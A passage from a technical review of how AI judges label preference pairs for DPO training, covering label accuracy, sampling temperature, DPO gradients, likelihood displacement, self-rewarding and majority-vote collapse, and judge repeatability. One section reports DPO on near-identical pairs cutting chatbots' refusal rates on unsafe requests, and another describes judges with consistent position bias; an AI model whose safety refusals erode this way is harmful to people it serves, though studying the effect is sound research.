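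Yang and colleagues also tested the preference models on 2,000 human-labeled pairs. At 7B, the RLAIF model matched the human labels 35.6% of the time on harmlessness, and the RLCD model 52.4%. On helpfulness, the figures were 60.6% and 64.4%. At 30B, RLAIF scored 45.7% and RLCD 55.9% on harmlessness, and 66.2% and 66.7% on helpfulness.

The 35.6% is weaker evidence for the argument about similar pairs than it looks, because it points to a different failure. If noise had drowned out the labels, the preference model would have scored near 50%. It scored well below that, so the judge must have tended to favor the answers that people rejected. Yang and colleagues suggest two possible reasons, both of which would produce consistent errors. A small model asked which answer is "less harmful" may react to the word "harmful" itself, and the judging instructions also asked for helpfulness, which can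 conflict with harmlessness. The helpfulness results are a fairer test of the argument about similar pairs, and the advantage in those results was about four points at 7B and half a point at 30B.

### What relabeling the pairs revealed

RLCD changes both how the pairs are generated and who labels them. The relabeled variant helps to separate these effects because it keeps the contrasting pairs but has the judge label them. If the 7B judge had failed mainly because ordinary pairs were too similar, it should have done better on contrasting ones. But RLCD beat the relabeled variant by at least as much as it beat ordinary RLAIF. The comparison is indirect, since the team didn't test the two judge-labeled methods against each other, but it suggests that most of the benefit at 7B came from replacing the judge's labels.

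RLCD's contrasting prompts may not have widened the quality gap between answers much. A reward model trained on human preferences agreed with 68% of RLCD's helpfulness labels at 7B, compared with 56% of the RLAIF judge's. If this reward model is right, and quality is normally distributed with the same spread under both prompts, 68% accuracy means that the positive prompt raised average quality by about 0.66 standard deviations. That shift increases the typical (root-mean-square) gap between two answers by only about 10%, but it also makes the direction of the gap more predictable, which RLCD's labels rely on. If the reward model makes random errors, the true shift was larger.

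Greater variety of wording doesn't explain the more accurate labels. In samples of 10,000 words from the helpfulness data at 7B, 95.4% of three-word sequences were distinct under both methods. That figure covers the whole dataset, so it doesn't measure how similar the two answers in each pair were.

Yang and colleagues also make a theoretical argument, using almost the same model of quality and noise as the arctangent formula. When quality and judge noise have equal spread, the judge's overall accuracy is 75%, but it labels only 52.8% of pairs correctly when their quality differs by at most 0.2 standard deviations. A judge can therefore have an average accuracy well above chance and still label close pairs almost at random. If the two prompts differ in average quality by three standard deviations, RLCD labels 57.4% of these close pairs correctly. With the shift of 0.66 estimated above, the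 figure would be about 52%, no better than the judge's.

At 30B the relabeled variant was competitive with RLCD, and GPT-4 preferred its story outlines 64% of the time. So a pair that is too similar for a weak judge can be usable for a stronger one. Showing the 30B judge worked examples first also helped, raising its preference model's agreement with people on harmlessness from 45.7% to 57.0%. GPT-4 rated the model trained this way as more harmless than RLCD's but less helpful, and many of the more harmless model's answers were the same vague apology.

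Yang and colleagues suggest that, with a sufficiently reliable judge, developers could deliberately make the two answers closer to create harder training examples. Both LLaMA judges were base models from 2023, so the 30B result is probably the better guide to current practice. But while a stronger judge can detect smaller gaps in quality, there is still no gap to detect when the answers are equally good.

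### What temperature does to the gap

Raising the temperature is the obvious way to get more varied answers. Wang and colleagues tried four temperatures with Gemma-2-9B, and Li and Khashabi tried three with Llama-3.1-8B. Both teams sampled several answers per prompt, had a separate reward model pick the best and worst, and trained on those pairs with DPO. The length-corrected win rates come from AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a GPT-4 model compares answers with those of a reference model. The two reward models use different scales.

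| Generator | Sampling | Average reward | Reward gap, chosen minus rejected | Win rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | Temperature 0.5 | 0.1498 | 0.0148 | 70.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Temperature 0.6 | 0.1498 | 0.0153 | 71.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Temperature 0.7 | 0.1498 | 0.0157 | 72.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Temperature 0.8 | 0.1497 | 0.0162 | 70.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Temperature 1 | −9.44 | Not reported | 26.9% |
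| Llama-3.1-8B | Temperature 2 | −10.56 | Not reported | 26.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Temperature 3 | −10.77 | Not reported | 26.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Asked for a different answer | −10.75 | Not reported | 21.4% |

For Gemma, raising the temperature from 0.5 to 0.8 widened the reward gap between the best and worst of five answers by 9% without lowering the average reward. Even at 0.5, the gap was more than three times the average reward difference between Gemma's own answers and those of the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, although picking the best and worst of five exaggerates it. Each of the five answers began with four tokens from Qwen, so the effect could be different for answers that Gemma writes alone.

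The win rate peaked at a temperature of 0.7. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a tradeoff: lower temperatures give pairs too similar to learn from, while higher temperatures give text the model would rarely write. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for a peak is weak, because all four win rates lie within two points and a test of 805 prompts has a standard error of roughly 1.5 points.

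Llama's average reward fell as the temperature rose, and when Li and Khashabi inspected the more varied answers, they found that most were worse. Having the model write one answer and then instructing it to write a different one had a similar effect on reward and did more damage to the trained model. Training on those pairs left its win rate at 21.4%, below the 24.4% it had before any preference training. Even at temperature 1, training on the sampled pairs lowered the average over eight other benchmarks to 60.2, from 60.9 for the untrained model. The main experiment, which sampled at temperature 0.7 and top-p 0.9, raised it to 62.1.

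Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues tested whether a higher temperature could make up for the narrowing caused by GRPO. They compared it with their own method, VPO, which trains a model to write several answers in sequence that do well on different scores. They measured the best of 30 answers from newly trained models, but didn't repeat the count of distinct scores at each temperature. On MuSiQue, raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.5 raised the GRPO model's best score from 0.767 to 0.788, while its average stayed at 0.735. The gap between the best and average scores therefore grew from 0.032 to 0.053. For the VPO model, the gap was already 0.184 at 0.7.

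A higher temperature helped more on EUREQA, a test in which the model identifies a chain of unnamed people and places. VPO's advantage in the best of 30 shrank from 0.034 to 0.014. The higher temperature recovered some of the lost variety, but it didn't eliminate VPO's advantage on either task.

The experiments conflict on whether a higher temperature lowers quality. Gemma's quality hardly fell up to 0.8, and the GRPO model's did not fall up to 1.5, but Llama's answers were clearly worse at 2 than at 1. These temperature ranges hardly overlap, which may account for much of the conflict. The GRPO model's output distribution had also become so narrow that even at 1.5 it probably had few bad alternatives to sample. In the experiments that measured the spread in quality, a higher temperature widened it only modestly.

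None of these experiments used the generator as its own judge. They show how large a gap between candidates temperature can produce, but a model judging its own outputs might detect less of that gap. Raising the temperature may also increase judge noise if the pipeline samples its verdicts at the same temperature. If we take Gemma's 9% as the increase in $Q$, raising the temperature from 0.5 to 0.8 would make the labels more accurate only if judge noise grew by less than 9%.

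### When more variety does not help

In the arctangent formula, label accuracy depends on how much quality varies, not on how high it is. A generator that mixes poor answers with terrible ones can therefore produce very accurate labels, but training on them may achieve little. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) argues from the mathematics of the DPO loss that it does not directly raise the probability of excellent answers if the pairs contain none. The paper recommends choosing data with high-reward answers as well as clear preferences. This could explain the Llama results, since sampling at a higher temperature may have widened the quality gap while making the chosen answers worse. That explanation can't be checked without the reward gaps.

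Li and Khashabi tested the premise more directly by training on selected parts of UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers from many different models. They kept between 10% and 50% of the pairs, choosing those with the highest total reward, the widest reward gap or the least similar answers, among other criteria. They tried selecting for dissimilar answers because earlier work had found that similar pairs can harm DPO training itself. Selecting for high reward worked best at every size except 50%. But answers from many models probably differ in quality more than two samples from one model do. The result shows that selecting for a wider gap is not best when most pairs already have one, but it is weaker evidence about pairs with almost no gap.

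They also trained on an equal mix of UltraFeedback data and the model's own answers, which reached a win rate of 29.4%, compared with 27.3% for the model's own answers alone. The mix had more varied answers but also a much higher average reward (−3.39, compared with −9.44 at temperature 1), so we can't credit the improvement to variety alone. Keeping only the high-reward part of UltraFeedback in the mix raised the win rate further.

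The MuSiQue counts show the same distinction within a single model. Before reinforcement learning, 30 answers to a question contained 4.04 distinct sets of scores on average, but only 0.88 reached half the maximum score. Most of the variety was among weak answers, and pairs drawn from it could teach the model to avoid very bad answers. After GRPO, there were 1.33 distinct sets, of which 1.09 reached half the maximum. After VPO, there were 3.33, of which 2.44 did, so a model can improve without its answers all becoming equally good.

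## What near-identical pairs do to training

A pipeline may assign a preference label to two equally good candidates and train on them. The DPO gradient sets the direction and size of the change that each pair makes to the weights.

### The DPO gradient

For one pair, the DPO loss is $-\log\sigma(m)$, where $m = \beta\,(h(y_w) - h(y_l))$ is the margin by which training has so far moved the model toward the chosen answer. The slope of $-\log\sigma(m)$ is $-(1-\sigma(m))$. The reference model never changes, so only the log-probabilities under the model in training contribute to the slope of $m$. The chain rule then gives

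$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\,\big(1-\sigma(m)\big)\,(g_w - g_l), \quad\text{where}\quad g_w = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x),\;\; g_l = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$$

For each weight in the model, $g_w$ gives the rate at which the log-probability of the chosen answer rises as that weight increases, and $g_l$ gives the same rate for the rejected answer. Gradient descent on the loss moves the weights along $g_w - g_l$. The factor $1-\sigma(m)$ scales the step. It starts at 0.5 for every pair and falls toward zero as the margin $m$ grows, so pairs that the model already separates well contribute little.

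If the two answers are identical, $g_w$ equals $g_l$, so the update is exactly zero whichever copy is labeled "chosen". The pair wastes computation but does no harm.

If the answers share most of their tokens, only part of the update cancels. A model's log-probability for an answer is a sum over its tokens, each conditioned on the text before it. Tokens in a shared opening follow the same text in both answers, so their terms cancel exactly. After the first differing token, even matching tokens follow different text, so their terms may nearly cancel but usually don't cancel exactly.

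If a model writes numbers one digit at a time, and two otherwise identical responses end "17 × 24 = 408" and "17 × 24 = 418", their gradients cancel for everything up to and including the 4. At the next digit, the softmax formula makes the difference between the two gradients, measured on the token scores, +1 for "0", −1 for "1" and zero for every other token, however long the shared text is. If the label is right, training on the pair targets the model's exact error, so near-identical wording is no obstacle when the quality gap lies in the part that differs.

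Conversely, two equally good poems with no line in common produce a large update, and the label alone determines its direction. At the start of training, when the scaling factor is 0.5 whichever poem is labeled as preferred, a pair whose label is correct with probability $P$ produces on average $2P-1$ times the update of a correctly labeled pair. If 60% of labels are correct, the average update is a fifth of what it would be with perfect labels. At 50%, the average is zero, although the individual updates are no smaller.

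### When the chosen answer becomes less likely

The DPO loss falls whenever the chosen answer gains on the rejected one, even if both become less likely. A small step on a single pair changes the log-probability of the chosen answer in proportion to

$$g_w \cdot (g_w - g_l) = \lVert g_w\rVert^2 - g_w \cdot g_l$$

The chosen answer therefore becomes less likely if $g_w \cdot g_l$ exceeds $\lVert g_w\rVert^2$. This requires the two gradients to point in similar directions and the rejected answer's gradient to be larger. For example, if $g_w$ has length 1, $g_l$ has length 1.5 and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.8, the chosen answer's log-probability falls by 0.2 units while the rejected answer's falls by 1.05. The margin grows, which lowers the loss, but the lost probability goes to answers outside the pair.

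Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, named this effect likelihood displacement. They call it benign if the answers that gain probability are as good as the chosen one and catastrophic if they are much worse. To isolate the cause, they trained three models on one prompt at a time, with one-token answers. Each prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement. They first trained each model to give the preferred token, then used DPO to favor it over another token. The table gives averages over ten runs, each with a different prompt.

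| Model | Preferred token | Rejected token | Probability of preferred token, before and at its lowest | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Other forms of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Another form of "no", but also "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.77 | Other forms of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Other forms of "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |
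| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other forms of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Other forms of "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |

When the two tokens had opposite meanings, the probability went to variants of the preferred one, such as "yes" with a space in front, so a fall in the chosen answer's probability is not harmful in itself. When the two tokens were close in meaning, some of the probability went to tokens with the opposite meaning.

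This happens because of how the model scores tokens. It represents the text so far as a list of numbers, the hidden embedding. Each possible next token has its own list, and the model computes the token's score by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Suppose each list had just one number, running from disagreement to agreement, with "Never" at −1.5, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at +1. To favor "No" over "Never", DPO moves the hidden embedding in the direction of "No" minus "Never", which is +0.5, toward agreement. A step of that size lowers the score of "Never" by 0.75 and the score of "No" by 0.5, so "No" gains on "Never", but it also raises the score of "Yes" by 0.5. Training also adjusts the tokens' own lists, which helps "No", so this outcome can happen but is not inevitable.

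### The CHES score

For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a score that predicts which pairs cause displacement. Let $S_w$ be the sum of the model's hidden embeddings over all the tokens of the chosen answer, and $S_l$ the same sum for the rejected one. The centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, is

$$\text{CHES} = S_w \cdot S_l - \lVert S_w\rVert^2$$

CHES has the same form as the condition under which the chosen answer's probability falls, with summed embeddings in place of gradients. The derivation treats the embeddings as if training could adjust them freely, and replaces a set of coefficients, most of which are positive in practice, with 1. Two identical answers score zero, not the maximum, even though Razin and colleagues describe CHES as a measure of similarity. The score is highest when the rejected answer's summed embedding points the same way as the chosen answer's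 and is larger. Length therefore strongly affects the score. Over 99% of the inner products between Llama-3-8B's embeddings were positive on UltraFeedback, so a rejected answer can score high just by being longer.

To test the score, the team ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback, took five groups of 512 pairs spanning the lowest to highest scores, and trained a separate copy of the model on each. The higher the group's scores, the more probability the chosen answers lost, except in the lowest-scoring group, where they gained. Neither ranking the pairs by edit distance (the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other) nor comparing only the last hidden embedding of each answer usefully predicted these changes. Overlap in wording is thus a poor guide to which pairs cause the loss, which fits the arithmetic example.

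The experiment most relevant to self-generated pairs was meant to make two chatbots refuse more unsafe requests. Each chatbot wrote two answers to each request, and a separate judge model classified each answer as a refusal or not. Refusals were preferred to non-refusals, and a reward model picked the preferred answer when both had the same label. Both chatbots already refused most of the time, so in over 70% of pairs both answers were refusals. After DPO on these pairs, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The rates on unseen prompts fell by similar amounts.

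The harm in this result came from training on pairs without the intended difference, whichever answer was labeled "chosen". A poor judge doesn't explain it, because breaking ties at random had much the same effect, and so did training only on pairs of two refusals or only on pairs of two non-refusals.

Filtering by CHES prevented the drop. The team corrected the score for length and kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but keeping more brought the problem back. Adding a term to the loss that directly raises the chosen answer's probability also prevented the drop, but filtering led to higher refusal rates. Pairs with one refusal and one non-refusal tended to have the lowest scores, so the filter probably kept mostly pairs with a real quality gap. Discarding pairs in which the judge put both answers in the same class might have worked nearly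 as well.

### How far the explanation reaches

Likelihood displacement is well established. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven works that report or analyze it. Researchers agree less on how much of it is due to similarity between the responses in a pair.

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) measured the gradients directly in *DPO-Shift*. Using a version of Llama 3 8B that had not yet had preference training, they found that $g_w \cdot g_l$, the dot product of the log-probability gradients for the chosen and rejected answers, was positive for 71.4% of UltraFeedback test pairs. A pair's own update would lower the chosen answer's probability only if this product also exceeded $\lVert g_w\rVert^2$, so this would happen in at most 71.4% of pairs. An update would lower the rejected answer's probability in 81.7% of pairs.

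*DPO-Shift* illustrates displacement with two UltraFeedback pairs. In one, both answers are "Female.", so the gradient is zero and the pair can't cause displacement. In the other, which is a better example, both answers say that Dan got a coke out of the cooler, but only the chosen one adds that Dan is the protagonist. The paper's method multiplies the rejected answer's term in the loss by a number slightly below 1, which makes the chosen answer more likely than under ordinary DPO but leaves a smaller margin between the two answers.

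Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, found displacement only when they took a training step on many pairs at once, after which many of the chosen answers lost probability. After one step on a single pair, the chosen answer became more likely and the rejected one less likely, while a third answer close in meaning to the chosen one also became more likely. They attribute the displacement partly to related meanings across the dataset, since an update that makes one pair's rejected answer less likely can do the same to another pair's chosen answer. Razin and colleagues did find displacement with a single prompt, but they trained for longer and picked tokens that were likely to show it. The two results are compatible, and they imply that checking pairs one at a time will miss some of the risk.

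Another cause does not depend on the two answers being similar. The DPO loss depends on the logarithm of each answer's probability, and a logarithm is steepest near zero. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out that lowering an already small probability reduces the loss more than raising a large one by the same amount, so the rejected answer can dominate training. If training lowers the probability of both answers, that probability moves to answers outside the training data.

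*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) accepts the CHES result and links displacement to noisy pairs, in which the preference signal is weak or ambiguous. A model that writes both candidates at one temperature is likely to produce many such pairs. But Razin and colleagues infer that displacement is often benign in ordinary preference training, since that training usually improves a model's general helpfulness. The refusal experiment was unusually vulnerable to displacement because most of its pairs lacked the difference it was meant to teach.

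### Temporal self-rewarding

Displacement concerns where an update moves probability. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang et al.), which reported the ninefold fall in the score gap, claims that as the candidates become more alike, the update itself disappears and self-rewarding training collapses.

Their argument starts from the difference $g_w - g_l$. They assume that each answer corresponds to a point in the model's space of internal representations, $v_w$ for the chosen answer and $v_l$ for the rejected one, and that the gradient changes smoothly from point to point. A smooth function can't change by more than its steepest slope multiplied by the distance traveled, so

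$$\lVert g_w - g_l \rVert \le C\,\lVert v_w - v_l \rVert$$

where $C$ is the steepest slope along the line between the two points. If the points move together and $C$ stays bounded, the update shrinks to zero. In their Llama 3.1 8B run, the representations of the chosen and rejected answers did become more similar as the score gap shrank.

The proposed remedy takes the two answers from different stages of training. Each round has these steps:

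1. The current model and the initial model each write seven answers to every prompt, and the current model scores all fourteen.
2. The current model's best answer is the chosen one. The rejected one is the lowest-scoring of the fourteen, which is often an answer from the initial model.
3. DPO on these pairs produces a temporary "future" model.
4. The future model writes seven more answers, and the current model scores them. If the best of these beats the chosen answer, it takes its place.
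5. DPO on the revised pairs, starting again from the current model, produces the model for the next round.

Because each round trains twice, the team compared two rounds of this method with four of ordinary self-rewarding. Generation used temperature 1 and top-p 1, and the paper lists no separate settings for judging, so the baseline appears to be the fully shared setup. The team also tested a version without the future model and repeated the main comparison with Auto-J, an outside judge model, in two sizes. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, evaluated by GPT-4o. The initial model scored 6.0%, or 8.7% when corrected for length.

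| Training method | Judge | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Final, length-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rewarding | Itself | 11.0% | 15.7% | 17.1% | 19.7% | 19.9% |
| Initial model's answers added, no future model | Itself | 11.6% | 19.7% | 27.2% | 29.1% | 25.7% |
| Full temporal method | Itself | 19.1% | 29.4% | – | – | 27.9% |
| Self-rewarding | Auto-J 6B | 14.8% | 19.1% | 20.5% | 22.4% | 21.0% |
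| Full temporal method | Auto-J 6B | 24.5% | 28.6% | – | – | 22.3% |
| Self-rewarding | Auto-J 13B | 14.3% | 22.8% | 28.1% | 28.9% | 19.6% |
| Full temporal method | Auto-J 13B | 31.3% | 35.4% | – | – | 19.9% |

Most of the benefit came from the initial model's answers. Without the future model, the method ended within half a point of the full version, or about two points after correction for length. The method's lead over ordinary self-rewarding also grew as the explanation predicts. The lead was 0.6 points in the first round, when the current model is the initial model and the only difference is a wider choice of rejected answers. It then rose to 4.0 and 10.1 points before falling to 9.4.

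This supports the idea that a shrinking gap holds self-rewarding back, but it doesn't show that gradient size is the reason. Taking rejected answers from a weaker model also makes the labels more accurate, since the judge has a wider quality gap to detect. The arctangent formula predicts that benefit even if the updates stay the same size.

The results with outside judges are harder to interpret. Replacing the self-judge with the larger Auto-J raised the raw win rate of ordinary self-rewarding from 19.7% to 28.9%, about as much as adding the initial model's answers did. After correction for length, however, the model trained with Auto-J scored 19.6%, slightly below the 19.9% with the self-judge, so longer answers may account for the apparent gain. The temporal method had the higher raw win rate with every judge, but its final length-corrected lead was 8.0 points with the self-judge, 1.4 with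 the smaller Auto-J and 0.3 with the larger one. With the larger Auto-J, its length-corrected score was 26.6% after the first round and fell in the second.

The benefit also varied by model. The temporal method raised the final win rate from 18.1% to 35.9% for Qwen2.5-7B, from 27.6% to 35.2% for Mistral-7B, and from 32.9% to 33.7% for Llama 3.1 70B, whose gain was three points after correction for length. A narrowing gap may therefore matter less for larger models, although one model of that size is not much evidence.

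### Did self-rewarding collapse?

In this experiment, the baseline's win rate rose from 11.0% to 19.7% over the same four rounds in which the score gap shrank ninefold, so the baseline did not collapse. Its gains fell from 5.0 and 4.7 points in the first two rounds to 1.4 and 2.6 in the last two, and scores on two other benchmarks slipped slightly in the last round. This looks like slowing progress, which could also happen because the easiest improvements come first.

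The theorem doesn't imply a collapse either. It gives an upper limit on the update, which isn't informative unless $C$ is known. In the arithmetic example, the two answers could have very similar representations, yet their gradients at the deciding digit differ as much as for any two tokens, so $C$ would have to be large for that pair. The experiment also measured the cosine similarity of the representations, while the bound depends on the distance between them.

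The proof also makes a strong assumption about how texts relate to their representations. It treats answers as points in a continuous space and assumes that texts and representations match one-to-one, but there are no intermediate answers between "408" and "418" along which a gradient could change smoothly. Replacing the probability of a text with the probability density of its representation also introduces a correction term, which the proof leaves out of the gradient. Leaving it out would be valid only if training did not change how the model represents a text.

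Even a real fall in gradient size need not slow training. Most language-model training uses Adam or a close relative, which divides each update by a running average of recent gradient sizes. Hwang and Hwang (2026) note in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* that Adam is insensitive to the gradient's overall scale, apart from a small constant. If every gradient in a round became nine times smaller, the steps would stay about the same size. But Adam rescales errors too, so when the candidates are close and the labels nearly random, it can turn small, inconsistent gradients into full-sized steps in poor directions. A shrinking gap is therefore more likely to make training erratic than to stop it.

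### Collapse under majority-vote rewards

Researchers have shown collapse more clearly in majority-vote training, a related kind of self-training that uses no judge. The model samples a group of answers to a question and gets a reward for each answer that matches the most common one.

Many of these methods use GRPO, which subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. If a share $v$ of the group gives the majority answer, each of those answers gets $\sqrt{(1-v)/v}$ and each of the others gets $-\sqrt{v/(1-v)}$. These values are +0.77 and −1.29 when 10 of 16 answers agree, and +0.26 and −3.87 when 15 of 16 agree. *JURY-RL* (2026) attributes collapse to this penalty for departing from the consensus, which grows as the consensus strengthens, whether or not the consensus is right. When all the answers agree closely, DPO's updates instead shrink or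 cancel.

Hwang and Hwang proved that, for a single question, a higher temperature doesn't prevent this collapse as long as training computes probabilities at the same temperature used for sampling. Dividing the scores by the temperature $T$ also divides the gradient by $T$, so the scaled scores follow the same path as at a temperature of 1, but $T^2$ times more slowly. From the same starting probabilities, collapse would take four times as long at a temperature of 2. They also ran 64 simulations at temperatures from 0.6 to 2, with different optimizers, rewards and starting points, including some where the training and sampling temperatures differed. In 62 of them, the model collapsed onto the same answer.

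Temperature's effect on the speed of collapse depends on how one measures collapse. In one set of simulations, Hwang and Hwang measured every model at temperature 1, whatever its training temperature. A model that still gives varied answers at temperature 2 may already give only one at 1. This could explain why the time to collapse fell from 950 steps with training at temperature 1 to 100 at temperature 2, which seems to contradict the proof. In language-model training, *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) reports that temperatures of 0.6 and 0.8 sharpened the model quickly and made the accuracy of its majority labels unstable, which is consistent with the model settling early on a majority answer that may be wrong.

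A bonus for rare answers prevented collapse. Hwang and Hwang trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 128 math problems, half of which they picked because the model's most common answer was wrong. Without the bonus, between 66% and 79% of the problems that began without a dominant answer had collapsed after 200 steps, meaning that one answer made up at least 95% of the samples. With the bonus, at most 2% had. The model trained with the bonus found a correct answer within 32 attempts on 71% of problems, compared with 56% without it. But its accuracy on a single attempt was 36.5%, compared with 48.1% for the model allowed to collapse and 35.4% before training. Collapse can raise average accuracy while removing the alternatives a judge could have picked.

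The result on temperature doesn't extend to training on many questions at once. In *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, Ding (2026) trained a small network to decide which of two sums was larger, and found that a higher temperature made collapse more likely. "Collapse" here has a different meaning, which is that the model gives the same answer to every question. The network uses the same weights for all questions, so a slight push toward one answer affects all of them. The push grows while the model is still undecided on many questions, and a higher temperature leaves it undecided on more. When Ding redesigned the network to make this shared push impossible, it never collapsed in this way, and restoring the push brought collapse back.

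Collapse is also easy to overlook. *Steepest Paths First* (2026) reports a majority-vote run that converged on single answers while average token entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads probability across possible next tokens, fell by only 0.015 nats. The model had settled on one choice at a few decisive tokens, but the average barely changed because it also included many routine tokens.

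Majority-vote training can work well before it collapses. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) finds that it gives most of the improvement that training on true answers does, as long as the votes come from the current model. Votes from the frozen starting model were almost as accurate but led to much smaller updates.

Judged pairs differ from this setting in two ways that limit the comparison. A majority vote rewards agreement, so the reward rises as the answers converge, whereas a judge's verdict on two near-identical answers doesn't reward the model for their similarity. Majority voting also needs answers that a program can match exactly, such as numbers, while judged pairs can cover essays and advice.

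The proof about temperature doesn't apply here either. Standard DPO computes probabilities at temperature 1 even if the pipeline sampled the candidates at another temperature. If the pipeline also samples its verdicts at the shared temperature, changing that temperature changes the labels too. The two settings are most similar when a judge consistently prefers the most typical answer, because its verdicts then reward much the same answers as a majority vote.

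## When the judge's verdicts vary at random

Even when one candidate is clearly better, a judge may pick it on one call and reject it on the next. Lowering the judge's temperature usually makes its verdicts steadier, but not necessarily more accurate.

### Repeatability and accuracy

Repeatability is how often a judge reaches the same verdict on the same text. Accuracy is how often it picks the better answer, which researchers check against human ratings or known correct answers. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) measures the two separately because a judge can give consistent scores that people disagree with.

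Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs. On 60 of them it picks the better answer with probability 0.7, and on the other 40 with probability 0.45. If the pipeline samples the verdicts, the judge labels 42 + 18 = 60 pairs correctly on average. Its flip rate, the share of verdicts that differ from the majority verdict for their pair, is 36%. If the pipeline always takes the most likely verdict, the judge is right on the first 60 pairs and wrong on the other 40 every time, so its accuracy is still 60% but its flip rate is zero.

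In the earlier formula $s = q + b + e$, temperature 0 stops $e$ from changing between calls, so $e$ acts like the bias $b$ and the judge's error remains. Whether accuracy improves depends on which answer the judge is more likely to pick in each pair. If it had picked the better answer with probability 0.7 on all 100 pairs, taking the most likely verdict would have raised accuracy from 70% to 100%.

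Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, ran 21 judges at temperature 0 and found a clear case of repeatable error in Qwen 3 8B. Its test-retest reliability was 0.992, where 1 means perfect agreement with itself, the highest among the judges tested for reliability. But on JudgeBench, a set of pairs in which one answer is objectively correct, it matched the label only about 65% of the time, and its chance-corrected agreement was the third-lowest of the 21. One cause was a strong preference for answers in a particular position, which repeated runs don't reveal because the error is consistent.

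*LLM4Trust* (2026) reports a similar separation on a different task, evaluating trust. Lower temperatures made five repeated outputs more alike, but temperature had no clear relationship with accuracy.

### How often verdicts flip

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compare 29 pairs of answers 50 times each at temperature 1. One answer in each pair came from GPT-4o-mini and the other from GPT-4o. Yagubyan picked pairs that were close in quality, and the judges' average scores for the two sets of answers were 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. A judge could prefer either answer or declare a tie.

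The average flip rate was 13.3% for GPT-4o-mini and 13.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Most flips came from a minority of pairs. The median was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but eight pairs per judge had flip rates above 20%. The highest was 56%, on a reasoning question where the most common verdict was a tie. A rate above 50% is possible because there are three possible verdicts, so the most common one can have less than half the votes.

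Two calls on the same pair disagree with each other more often than one call disagrees with the majority. The results for individual pairs imply that two calls would disagree about 18% of the time or more with either judge, so a pipeline that judges each pair once could get different labels for nearly one pair in five if it ran again.

Yagubyan also simulated majority votes by drawing from the 50 recorded verdicts. On average across pairs, one vote matched the 50-vote majority 86.6% of the time, and it took about three votes to reach 90% and 11 to reach 95%. But for the 15 pairs with flip rates of at least 10%, reaching 90% took 15 votes, and even 50 votes fell short of 95%. If a judge's verdicts on a pair split 56 to 44 between two options, a majority vote needs roughly 185 calls to find the judge's preferred answer 95% of the time.

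This simulation's target is the judge's own majority verdict, so 11 votes make a label stable but not necessarily correct. The two judges' majority verdicts agreed on only 22 of the 29 pairs. In a further test on ten of the questions, rewording the judging prompt changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases, although some of those majorities may have been narrow enough to change by chance.

The same study suggests that scoring two close answers separately is less repeatable than comparing them directly. The average score gap within a pair was 0.19 points for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini, while repeated scores for the same answer had a standard deviation of about 0.6. If the scores are roughly normal, scoring each answer once would reproduce the judge's average preference only about 59% of the time at a gap of 0.19, and 66% at 0.36. A single direct comparison matched the majority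 verdict about 86% of the time. Some of that consistency may come from biases that affect comparisons but not separate scores.

### What remains at temperature zero

When Yagubyan repeated the comparison at temperature 0, with ten trials per pair, the average flip rate fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Part of this drop comes from using fewer trials, since a small sample makes the majority look larger by chance and so lowers the measured flip rate.

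Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to small numerical differences in how OpenAI's servers process each request. The order of the answers could be another cause. In the main run, the order varied randomly between trials, so the flip rates combine random variation with any effect of order. Yagubyan doesn't state whether the order also varied at temperature 0. If it did, a deterministic judge that always chose whichever answer came first would appear to flip whenever the order changed.

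The figures are consistent with this explanation. GPT-4.1-mini's flips at temperature 0 came from only seven pairs, which implies an average flip rate of about 33% for those pairs. If order alone had decided those verdicts, ten trials in random order would give an average of about 38%. But the figures don't rule out numerical differences, which could also produce high flip rates on pairs that the judge finds almost equal.

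A judge's scores can vary at temperature 0 even when it sees only one answer at a time, so that answer order plays no part. Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 score answers this way. At temperature 0, a single score per answer identified the best answer on 72.5% of prompts, and the average of eight scores did so on 77.1%. Averaging identical scores would not have changed the result, so the scores must have varied.

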